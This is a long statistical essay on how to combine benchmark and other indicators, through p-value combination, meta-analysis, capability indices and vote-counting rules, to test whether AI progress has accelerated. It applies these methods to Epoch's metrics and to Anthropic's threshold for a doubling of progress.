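Even with the right method, combining indicators that overlap this heavily adds little statistical power. Suppose a general acceleration gives each indicator a 50% chance of a significant result on its own. Combining ten such indicators with Stouffer's method would make detection almost certain if they were independent, but would raise the chance only to 66% if every pair had a correlation of 0.6.

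The analyst also has to choose the method in advance, because the table shows that the original ten can be significant at 1% or not significant at all, depending on the method.

### Bias that combining cannot remove

All these methods assume that, when nothing has changed, each p-value is below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on. P-values violate this assumption when the break date was chosen by searching the data and they weren't corrected for that search. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) warns that Fisher's and Stouffer's methods can go badly wrong when the assumption fails.

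Combining the p-values compounds the error. Suppose the search only halves every p-value. That adds 2 ln 2, or 1.39, to each term in Fisher's sum, and 13.9 to the total for ten indicators. Even if the indicators were independent and none had accelerated, the statistic would then exceed its 5% critical value of 31.4 about 62% of the time. Converting the p-values to e-values doesn't fix this, because a p-value that is too small produces an e-value that is too large.

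Each indicator's p-value has to be corrected for the search over dates before the p-values are combined. If the ten p-values came from joined segments with a search over the middle 70% of dates, the correction would raise the smallest from 0.001 to about 0.005, and Bonferroni's combined p-value from 0.010 to 0.05. Corrected p-values can also cause a problem in Stouffer's method. The Davies bound often exceeds 1 for a flat indicator, and an analyst who caps it at 1 gives that indicator a z-score of minus infinity, which makes the combined p-value 1 whatever the other nine p-values are. Simulating the whole search on artificial histories, and computing the combined statistic in each, avoids both problems.

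## Averaging estimates and testing a single index

A combined p-value can show that some indicators accelerated, but not by how much. Decisions usually depend on the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's safety threshold, for example, is twice an earlier rate. A p-value also depends on both the size of a change and how precisely it was measured. An indicator that sped up by 5% and one that tripled its pace can have nearly the same p-value if the first has a long, smooth record and the second a short, noisy one.

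Averaging the sizes avoids both problems. The result is a number people can act on, and an indicator that slowed down offsets one that sped up.

### The log of the slope ratio

An analyst can't average ECI points per year with time-horizon doublings per year. Slope ratios can be averaged because they have no units, but their logarithms are easier to work with. If one indicator doubles its pace and another halves it, the ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, which looks like a speed-up. Their natural logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average zero, which corresponds to no overall change.

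Uncertainty is also more symmetric on a log scale. METR's overall judgment in November was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The natural logarithms of 1.3 and 3 are both about 0.4 away from that of 2, while the figures themselves are 0.7 below 2 and 1.0 above it.

If the slopes before and after the break are b₁ and b₂, with independent standard errors s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

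√[(s₁/b₁)² + (s₂/b₂)²].

If a slope rises from 10 points a year (standard error 2) to 15 (standard error 2.25), the log ratio is 0.41, with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25.

This approximation fails when the early slope might be zero. The first five ECI records, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have a slope of 2.6 points a year, with a standard error of 1.1 and a 95% interval of −0.7 to 6.0. Dividing by a slope of zero gives an infinite ratio, and a negative ratio has no logarithm. The analyst could leave out such indicators, but those with the flattest early slopes tend to have the largest ratios, so this lowers the average. It is best to choose the rule for leaving out indicators before looking at the later slopes.

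Taking logs doesn't correct an uneven scale either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in the 2 to 30 minute range are unusually easy. If time horizons fall in that range on only one side of the break, the slope ratio partly reflects how easy the tasks are.

### Fixed-effect and random-effects averages

Meta-analysis is a set of methods, most familiar from medicine, for averaging estimates from separate studies. The eight log slope ratios below are invented. Their mean is 0.30, which is a 1.35-fold speed-up, and each has a standard error of 0.25, about what Epoch's interval for the ECI's slope ratio implies.

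| Subject | Log slope ratios | Distances from 0.30 | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 | +0.15, +0.35, +0.55 | +1.05 |
| Programming | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 | −0.20, −0.10, +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Other | −0.15, −0.05 | −0.45, −0.35 | −0.80 |

Fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every indicator sped up by the same factor and that the estimates differ only through noise. It weights each estimate yᵢ by wᵢ = 1/(standard error)², so the pooled estimate and its standard error are

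Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ and 1/√Σwᵢ.

Here each weight is 16, the pooled estimate is 0.30 and its standard error is 1/√128, or 0.09. The z-score is 3.4, which would be strong evidence of acceleration if the errors were independent.

Mathematics, programming and everything else probably didn't speed up by exactly the same factor. Random-effects meta-analysis lets the true log ratios vary around an average μ with variance τ², and estimates both. *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (DerSimonian and Laird, 1986) gives a method that, when the standard errors are equal, estimates τ² by subtracting the variance expected from noise from the variance of the estimates. The eight estimates have a variance of 0.118, and noise alone would give 0.25², or 0.0625, so τ² is about 0.055. Each weight becomes 1/(0.0625 + 0.055), and the standard error of the average rises from 0.09 to 0.12.

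When the standard errors differ, the two methods can give quite different averages. An indicator with a standard error of 0.1 gets 16 times the weight of one with 0.4 under fixed effects, but only 3.3 times under random effects with this τ². Neither set of weights reflects how much an indicator matters. A cheap multiple-choice test that hundreds of models have taken will outweigh an expensive test of realistic work because its slopes are measured more precisely.

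The random-effects model also gives a prediction interval, which covers the true slope ratio of an indicator that nobody has examined yet. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A Re-evaluation of Random-Effects Meta-Analysis*, calculate it as

μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is the critical value with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are estimates. For eight indicators t is 2.45, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 2.6. The interval for the average ratio is much narrower, from 1.06 to 1.71. So even if AI progress has clearly sped up on average, a new benchmark could easily show a slowdown. The prediction interval assumes that the new indicator comes from the same population as the eight, which would be doubtful for revenue if all eight were benchmarks. It is also only as good as τ², and eight estimates with this spread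 are compatible with any τ² from 0 to 0.43.

### Estimates that share their errors

The same releases set records on many benchmarks, so the eight errors are probably correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, eight indicators carry as much information as about 1.5 independent ones, by the earlier formula for the effective number of indicators.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
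| Fixed effects: standard error | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| z-score | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 95% interval for the average ratio | 1.14 to 1.61 | 0.91 to 2.00 |
| Between-indicator variance τ² | 0.055 | 0.093 |
| Random effects: standard error | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| z-score | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 95% interval for the average ratio | 1.06 to 1.71 | 0.86 to 2.11 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new indicator | 0.71 to 2.58 | 0.53 to 3.43 |

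The pooled estimate is 1.35 in every case. But with correlated errors, the fixed-effect interval runs from a slight slowdown to a doubling, so the eight indicators aren't enough to tell whether progress accelerated.

Correlation raises τ² because a shared error moves all the estimates together without spreading them apart. Only 40% of the noise variance, or 0.025, contributes to the spread, so more of the spread must come from real differences between indicators. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too confident about the average and overestimate how much the indicators agree.

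Nobody knows the correlation, and meta-analysts have two standard ways of coping. A multilevel model groups related indicators and writes estimate i in group j as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where aⱼ is what the whole group shares, uᵢⱼ is particular to the indicator and eᵢⱼ is noise. If most of the variation lies between subjects, the model gives the three subjects roughly equal weight, and the pooled log ratio falls from 0.30 to about 0.26 because mathematics no longer counts three times. However, the usual version assumes that the noise terms are independent unless the analyst supplies their correlations.

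Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010) proposed the other approach in *Robust Variance Estimation in Meta-Regression With Dependent Effect Size Estimates*. The analyst sorts the estimates into clusters that are independent of one another, and measures the uncertainty from how far whole clusters fall from the average. For n equally weighted estimates in m clusters, the squared standard error is

[m/(m − 1)] × Σⱼ (sum of distances in cluster j)² / n².

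If the members of a cluster err in the same direction, their distances add up instead of cancelling, so the formula allows for correlation within a cluster even when that correlation is unknown. Treating each of the eight indicators as its own cluster gives a standard error of 0.12, the same as random effects with independent errors. With the three subjects as clusters, the sum of squares is 1.05² + 0.25² + 0.80² = 1.805, and the standard error is √(1.5 × 1.805/64), or 0.21.

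Three clusters are too few to give a good estimate of how much clusters vary. The analyst has at most two degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 4.3 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval for the average ratio runs from about 0.56 to 3.3. Hedges and colleagues' simulations suggested that the method becomes accurate with 20 to 40 independent studies. Tipton (2015), in *Small Sample Adjustments for Robust Variance Estimation With Meta-Regression*, worked out corrections for smaller collections but found that the results remain unreliable below about four degrees of freedom. A collection of AI indicators might have five or six clusters at best.

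A more basic problem is that the clusters aren't independent, because a strong release can set records in mathematics and programming on the same day. Suppose one such release raises all eight log ratios by 0.2. The pooled estimate also rises by 0.2, but each ratio's distance from the average stays the same, and so does the robust standard error. If the analyst instead puts all eight ratios in one cluster, the distances sum to zero and the formula no longer gives a usable standard error. Robust variance estimation helps with overlap within a subject, but it can't account for noise that all the indicators share.

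Resampling whole releases accounts better for the correlation between benchmarks, because it keeps each release's scores together. With 10 or 15 frontier releases, though, the result is only rough. A table like the one above, repeated for several plausible correlations, is probably the fairest summary.

### Benchmarks chosen by how models perform

The performance of existing AI models influences which benchmarks people create, use and abandon. This selection starts before anyone has run an analysis, earlier than the publication bias that meta-analysts in medicine worry about. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models" and suggests that a common measurement artefact could explain why the ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024.

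Researchers usually launch a benchmark when current models do badly on it and lose interest once models do well. Epoch, for instance, gives priority in its database to benchmarks that are not yet saturated, according to Ho and colleagues. This selection strongly affects trends in raw scores, which follow an S-shaped curve even when ability rises steadily. If researchers stopped running each benchmark once scores reached 50%, every series would show an acceleration and none would show the later slowdown. Converting scores to log-odds removes most of this effect, though not for scores very close to zero.

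Filtering questions against a particular model causes a different distortion. Suppose the writers try 1,000 questions on a model that has an even chance of answering each one correctly, and keep the 500 or so that it gets wrong. The model starts at 0% on the new benchmark, but if its answers vary purely by chance, it would score about 50% on a second attempt. Real models are more consistent, so the rebound is smaller, but it still raises the next release's score on top of any real progress. This makes the start of a benchmark's series too steep, which could hide a later acceleration.

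Analysts introduce further selection when they choose which benchmarks to discuss. If 20 indicators haven't accelerated, and their log ratios have independent errors with a standard error of 0.25, the eight highest will average about 0.23. That is an apparent 1.26-fold speed-up, which would account for most of the 1.35-fold speed-up in the example. A funnel plot, which sets each estimate against its precision, can sometimes reveal this selection. The imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones, and if they lie mostly above, some low estimates are probably missing. With only eight indicators, an uneven scatter could easily be due to chance.

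Developers may also train for the benchmarks whose scores they expect to publish. Ho and colleagues tested this by splitting recent benchmarks into those on which at least one major developer had published a score and those on which none had, then estimating every model's capability from each set. The estimates were only 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers reported, or about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. Random splits often produced gaps that large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

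This is mildly reassuring, but the test had only 19 benchmarks and compared levels rather than slopes. A constant advantage on favoured benchmarks wouldn't change a trend's slope, but if the whole 0.12 advantage had appeared within a single year, it would have added about 22% to that year's slope on those benchmarks.

### Building one index and testing it once

Averaging slope ratios requires a measurable slope on both sides of the break for every indicator, and few benchmarks last that long. An analyst can instead combine the scores first and then fit a single trend. This needs no correction for testing many indicators, provided the analyst commits to one index beforehand. The ECI, Anthropic's AECI and Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software are all available, and trying each in turn would create a new family of tests that needs its own correction.

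The ECI builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had answered different questions. The same formula, score = σ(α[C − D]), lets the index compare models that have taken different tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness α of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. Those scores have log-odds of 1 and −2, so the second benchmark is 3 units harder. Model B scores 50% on the harder benchmark, which is a log-odds of 0, so B is 2 units above A. B never took the easier test, but the formula predicts it would score 95%.

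This example also shows how a false acceleration could arise. If the harder benchmark's steepness were estimated at 0.5 instead of 1, the same scores would put B 4 units above A instead of 2. Estimates of recent models' ability depend mostly on hard, recent benchmarks, so underestimating those benchmarks' steepness exaggerates recent progress.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to jointly estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. They fixed two of these values to set the scale and chose the other 253 to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a score, so they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

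The index predicts an outside indicator, METR's time horizon, fairly well. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. When Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. That range accounts only for random gaps in the data. The rate could shift further if people dropped benchmarks because of how models performed.

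Tests for acceleration depend on how the index weights benchmarks and which curve it uses to relate ability to scores. The index treats each benchmark as a unit, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as accurately as the S-curve. The two curves are similar in the middle but imply different gaps in ability between scores of 90% and 97%, so the choice can change a slope ratio when many scores are near the top or bottom.

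The original error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, which doesn't correspond to any stated probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a replacement with better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model produces many plausible versions of the whole index. An analyst can compute the slope ratio in each, and the spread of the ratios includes uncertainty about both the benchmarks and each model's score.

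### How often the index raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also tested whether an index like this can detect an acceleration. They simulated data in which the true capability of every model was known. In a typical run, 600 models arrived over ten years, and each was tested on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks, which grew harder at a steady pace. At the start of 2027, capability began to rise twice as fast. They estimated the index from the simulated scores and fitted a broken line to the frontier, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They declared an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

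With realistic noise, this rule detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the realistic level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

But the rule also declared an acceleration in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The two to three months is therefore the time until the rule raises an alarm, which is much earlier than anyone should believe it. If a doubling had a 10% chance of having happened and the rule never missed a real one, an alarm would raise that chance only to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

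The high rate isn't surprising, since the rule compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold and ignores the ratio's standard error. With a break date fixed in advance, a threshold of two gives false alarms 5% of the time only when the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.42 (0.69 divided by 1.645). With the scatter and release dates assumed in the earlier registered plan, the standard error falls below that after three new records, or about six months. It would take longer if the rule had to search for the break date.

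On real data, the same procedure placed a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of two, so the rule would not have flagged the acceleration that Epoch now reports.

The simulations were also easier than real data in some ways. The models' errors were independent, and the difficulty of the benchmarks followed a steady trend that did not depend on what the models could do.

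### Disagreements between indices

Two indices built by the same method seemed to give different results for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd reported outside estimates of about 161 on the ECI, roughly on the existing trend. On Anthropic's AECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and other multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI.

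A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that the 161 was a conversion of Anthropic's score. Both verdicts therefore rested on one measurement, and they differed because the AECI chart compared it with the trend for earlier Claude models, while the converted score allowed a comparison with the trend for all developers' models. Todd also raised the possibility that Anthropic had caught up with other developers. In Epoch AI's autumn 2025 snapshot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 and GPT-5, released nearly two months earlier, scored 150. Closing that 7.5-point gap would have added about six months of progress to Anthropic's series without moving the industry's frontier.

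Anthropic's scaling error did affect this comparison. Anthropic had fixed one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but that version scores 133.6 in Epoch's snapshot. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the error widened the gap between the two models from 16.4 points to 20, and a model that belonged at 159 would have appeared at 161. Correcting the error brings Mythos Preview closer to the industry's trend.

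A single score can also hide real differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, even though Astra trails on software. An analyst testing for acceleration would therefore include Astra in the frontier series for the general index and for mathematics, but not in the one for software.

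The gaps between predicted and actual scores can reveal such differences. In Ho and colleagues' fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. If those gaps grow over time, the index is averaging over subjects in which AI is progressing at different speeds.

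An index can also rise quickly while models remain below the standard needed for some kinds of work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 on the ECI, above the trend reasoning models had followed before Astra. A few days later, Hong (2026) described a test of those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

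METR's capability update of November 2026 raises the same problem. Kinniment and colleagues model METR's own index, the MCI, as well as time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, they had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Some other capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

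Adding such tasks to an index doesn't guarantee that it will reflect them. In a least-squares fit like Ho and colleagues', a benchmark's influence on a model's capability estimate is proportional to α²p²(1 − p)², where α is the benchmark's steepness and p is the predicted score. At equal steepness, a benchmark on which the model scores 5% has about 1/28 of the influence of one on which it scores 50%. If every model scores close to zero on tasks that require judgment, those tasks barely affect the index, and its slope depends almost entirely on tasks where models already succeed some of the time. Reporting the judgment tasks' scores as a separate indicator would keep that lack of progress visible.

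## Rules that count how many indicators agree

Many claims about AI progress come from a count, such as three metrics out of four speeding up. A count is easy to understand and doesn't require putting revenue and benchmark scores on the same scale. A k-of-n rule declares an acceleration when at least k of n indicators pass their own tests. Any one indicator is enough when k = 1, and all n must pass when k = n.

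If no indicator has accelerated and the tests are independent, each with false-alarm rate α, the chance of at least k false alarms is

Σ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators from n. With ten tests at the 5% level, the chance of no alarm is 59.9%, of exactly one 31.5% and of exactly two 7.5%. That leaves 1.2% for three or more.

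If the tests are perfectly correlated, either all ten indicators pass or none do, so the false-alarm rate is 5% for every value of k. The table compares independent tests with tests whose errors correlate at 0.6. The detection columns are for a hypothetical general acceleration that gives each indicator a 50% chance of passing.

| Indicators required, out of 10 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.6 | Detection, independent | Detection, correlation 0.6 |
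|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 22% | 99.9% | 87% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% | 99% | 78% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 95% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 4.2% | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 2.7% | 62% | 54% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 13% |

Correlation makes a three-of-ten rule nearly six times as likely to raise a false alarm, so an analyst who wants to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% must require four to agree. A count leaves out how small each p-value is, but with indicators this similar it loses little detection power. Stouffer's method, adjusted for correlation, detected the same acceleration 66% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, about what a rule between three and four of ten would achieve.

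### Showing that at least k indicators accelerated

Meeting a three-of-ten rule doesn't show that three indicators accelerated, because the rule's 1.2% false-alarm rate applies only when none has. Suppose developers trained hard for two of the ten benchmarks, and those two did speed up and are certain to pass. The rule is then met if any of the other eight gives a false alarm, which happens 34% of the time if the tests are independent.

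*Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses* (Benjamini and Heller, 2008) presents tests for the stronger claim that at least k of n indicators accelerated. The null hypothesis is that fewer than k did. The analyst discards the k − 1 smallest p-values and combines the remaining n − k + 1 with any valid method. With the Bonferroni method, the combined p-value is (n − k + 1) times the kth smallest p-value.

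The test is valid because, if fewer than k indicators accelerated, at least n − k + 1 did not. Discarding the k − 1 smallest p-values leaves the n − k + 1 largest. These can't give stronger evidence than the same number of p-values from unchanged indicators would, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below α.

The table applies this to the ten invented p-values from earlier sections (0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031, 0.042, 0.060, 0.21, 0.47 and 0.74).

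| Claim | Bonferroni, any dependence | Simes, positive dependence | Stouffer, correlation 0.6 | Fisher, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 accelerated | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.0000015 |
| At least 2 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.00006 |
| At least 3 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.0006 |
| At least 4 | 0.13 | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.004 |
| At least 5 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.019 |

Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05, but an analyst who knows nothing about the correlations between indicators can conclude only that at least one indicator accelerated. To conclude that five did, the analyst must assume that the indicators are independent.

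### When adding indicators makes a majority vote worse

Reviewers of medical and psychological research used to settle disputes by counting how many studies had found a significant effect. Hedges and Olkin (1980) showed in *Vote-Counting Methods in Research Synthesis* that this method can fail badly when the studies are small. If each study's chance of detecting a real effect is lower than the share of significant results the reviewer requires, adding studies makes the reviewer more likely to miss the effect.

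Suppose every indicator has accelerated, but each test has a 30% chance of detecting the change. If the tests are independent, a majority of them will be significant 16% of the time with five indicators, 8% with 11, and 2.6% with 21. As more indicators are added, the share of significant tests approaches 30%, so a majority rule becomes almost certain to miss the acceleration. The earlier test on nine ECI records had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a large acceleration, so a majority vote among many such tests would probably miss one too.

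The mathematics is the same as in Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote. If each is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If each is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse. A significance test differs from these jurors in that it is right 95% of the time when nothing has changed but perhaps only 30% of the time when something has.

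The remedy is to require a share of votes between each test's false-alarm rate and its power. With 39 independent tests, a majority rule would detect the acceleration in this example 0.4% of the time. Requiring six of the 39 votes would detect it 99% of the time and give a false alarm 1.2% of the time.

Hedges and Olkin also showed how to estimate the size of an effect from the count. If three of ten equally precise tests are significant, their power is probably near 30%, which corresponds to a typical rise in slope of about 1.1 standard errors. That estimate is more informative than reporting only that seven of the ten tests were not significant.

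Correlated jurors are much less useful. If each juror is right 60% of the time, but the impressions behind their votes correlate at 0.6, even an unlimited number of jurors would reach the right majority verdict only 63% of the time. Changing k can't fix this, because the jurors share the errors that matter most.

### Three of Epoch's four metrics

The best-known count of this kind comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 study, in which the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks accelerated but the WeirdML index did not.

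Epoch judged each metric by how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later data. It fitted each curve to an early part of the data and measured its errors on the rest, then added one observation to the early part and repeated this, a method called expanding-window validation. The early part initially ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

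This guards against overfitting, since a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly. On the three accelerating metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. But fitting the reasoning line requires at least two reasoning models, so its success shows that the new trend continued, not that the method would have predicted the change.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways:

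- only the models that set a record on release;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best score available on each day;
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

The daily series with straight lines addresses the worry that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The conclusions held under all four preparations of the data, which is some reassurance that they don't depend on which preparation was chosen. But the four preparations don't count as separate votes, because they reuse the same models.

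If nothing had changed, at least three of four independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would show a speed-up about one time in 2,000, but this would rise to one in 20 if the tests were perfectly correlated. The real metrics are closer to perfectly correlated, because the errors of the ECI and the time horizon matched closely and the ECI and the mathematics index share many benchmarks.

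The false-alarm rate also may not have been 5%. Epoch included a curve in its best-performing set if it performed best at least 5% of the time when small parts of the data were deleted, and it describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal test. If each metric had a 20% chance of falsely showing acceleration, three or more would do so 2.7% of the time if the metrics were independent and 20% of the time if they were identical. Epoch could estimate the actual false-alarm rate by running its whole procedure on artificial histories with straight trends.

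A rough partial conjunction test can use the earlier p-values for a searched break, about 0.04 for the ECI and 0.03 for the time horizon. Even if the mathematics index had a tiny p-value, the third smallest of the four would be at least 0.04, so the Bonferroni p-value for the claim that at least three accelerated is at least 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. This result is not conclusive, because the earlier tests used data only up to December 2025 and assumed independent errors. It does suggest that the charts supported "three of four" better than the statistical tests did.

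### How much WeirdML's dissent counts

How much WeirdML's flat result counts against an acceleration depends on how likely its test was to detect one. If the test would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time, a flat result is about nine times as likely when progress has not sped up as when it has. If the test would detect one only 30% of the time, a flat result is only about 1.4 times as likely, so it barely counts as disagreement.

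The test probably had low statistical power on WeirdML, which had a short record before reasoning models. With regular releases, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the record's length raised to the power 3/2, so a slope from a one-year record is nearly three times as uncertain as one from a two-year record.

An analyst could record such a result as an abstention, provided the rule for abstaining was set before the result was known. METR (2026) found a small version of this mistake in May, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. The report's summary of a staff survey about what Anthropic's model could do counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

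If WeirdML stayed flat because developers haven't trained models for its tight limits on attempts and tools, its disagreement with the other indicators is real, and the conclusion applies only to certain kinds of work.

Counting subjects would be better than counting metrics. An analyst could give one vote each to mathematics, programming, scientific work, writing and office tasks, and require at least three of the five to show a speed-up. Adding another mathematics benchmark would make the mathematics vote more reliable without adding another vote. Epoch's study couldn't have met this requirement, because few benchmarks outside mathematics and programming cover a long enough range of models. Epoch says it would like to include more benchmarks from other subjects.

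### Counting rules in economics

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) used a battery of tests to judge whether computing would soon make economic growth speed up without limit. In the paper's growth model, this happens if information can replace ordinary inputs easily enough. The model predicts that productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of the capital stock should all rise beforehand. Most of the tests were negative. Some trends moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

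A theory that predicts every one of these trends has to explain each failure, so agreement on a few isn't enough. Most claims about AI acceleration are less specific. An analyst who believes that reinforcement learning sped up mathematics and coding should expect some indicators not to steepen, while one who believes that all cognitive work sped up should expect every indicator to steepen. Analysts should therefore say which indicators must steepen for their claim to hold before they count how many did.

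The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates American recessions does not require a fixed number of indicators to agree. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It follows several monthly series, including income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. A decline that is extreme in depth, breadth or duration can qualify even if it is weaker on another of these criteria. The committee called the 2020 decline a recession, although it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

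This caution slows the committee down. Only in December 2008 did it announce that a recession had begun in December 2007. The committee can compare each new decline with more than 30 past business cycles, but nobody has a comparable list of past AI accelerations to use in tuning a rule.

### Anthropic's conditions for a doubling

A company applying a safety threshold has to turn this kind of evidence into a yes or a no. The threshold for automated research and development in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines conditions with "and" and "or" several times.

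Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two routes. On the first, one model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. On the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as both the fastest earlier rate and the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of this doubling, and it must seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

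An earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic acknowledged could mean progress in either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The policy now distinguishes the two, and the difference is large. Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. A threshold for doubled productivity would therefore have been much easier to reach than one for doubled progress in capabilities.

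Requiring every condition makes misses more likely. Suppose three conditions are true: the doubling, its cause and its likely continuation. If Anthropic would recognise each one 70% of the time, and the judgments were independent, it would recognise all three only 34% of the time. The words "plausible" and "likely" lower the bar for cause and continuation. If Anthropic recognised each of those two 90% of the time, it would recognise all three 57% of the time. But the lower bar also lets through more doublings that had another cause, such as a sudden increase in compute.

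Accepting either observation or expectation allows more false alarms, since a forecast can be wrong, but it can give an earlier warning. Zinner points out that benchmark trends steepen only after the research that produced the new models is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

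Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its public version. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but described an overall factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a better description than "less than two".

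METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. These opinions are highly correlated, since the researchers had studied much of the same data. In November, Cotra concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and without seeing the unredacted report. That judgment concerned a later date and drew on METR's newer estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up.

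The disagreement is partly about what to do with an estimate so close to the line. Suppose the uncertainty is as wide as METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies, a standard error of about 0.16 on the log ratio. A company could declare a doubling in any of three situations:

| Rule | True speed-up with an even chance of triggering it |
|---|---|
| The interval doesn't rule out two | 1.5 |
| The best estimate is at least two | 2.0 |
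| The whole interval is above two | 2.7 |

A company whose progress had exactly doubled would fail to detect the doubling 97.5% of the time under the last rule. A policy that sets a threshold of two but doesn't choose among these rules leaves out the most important decision.

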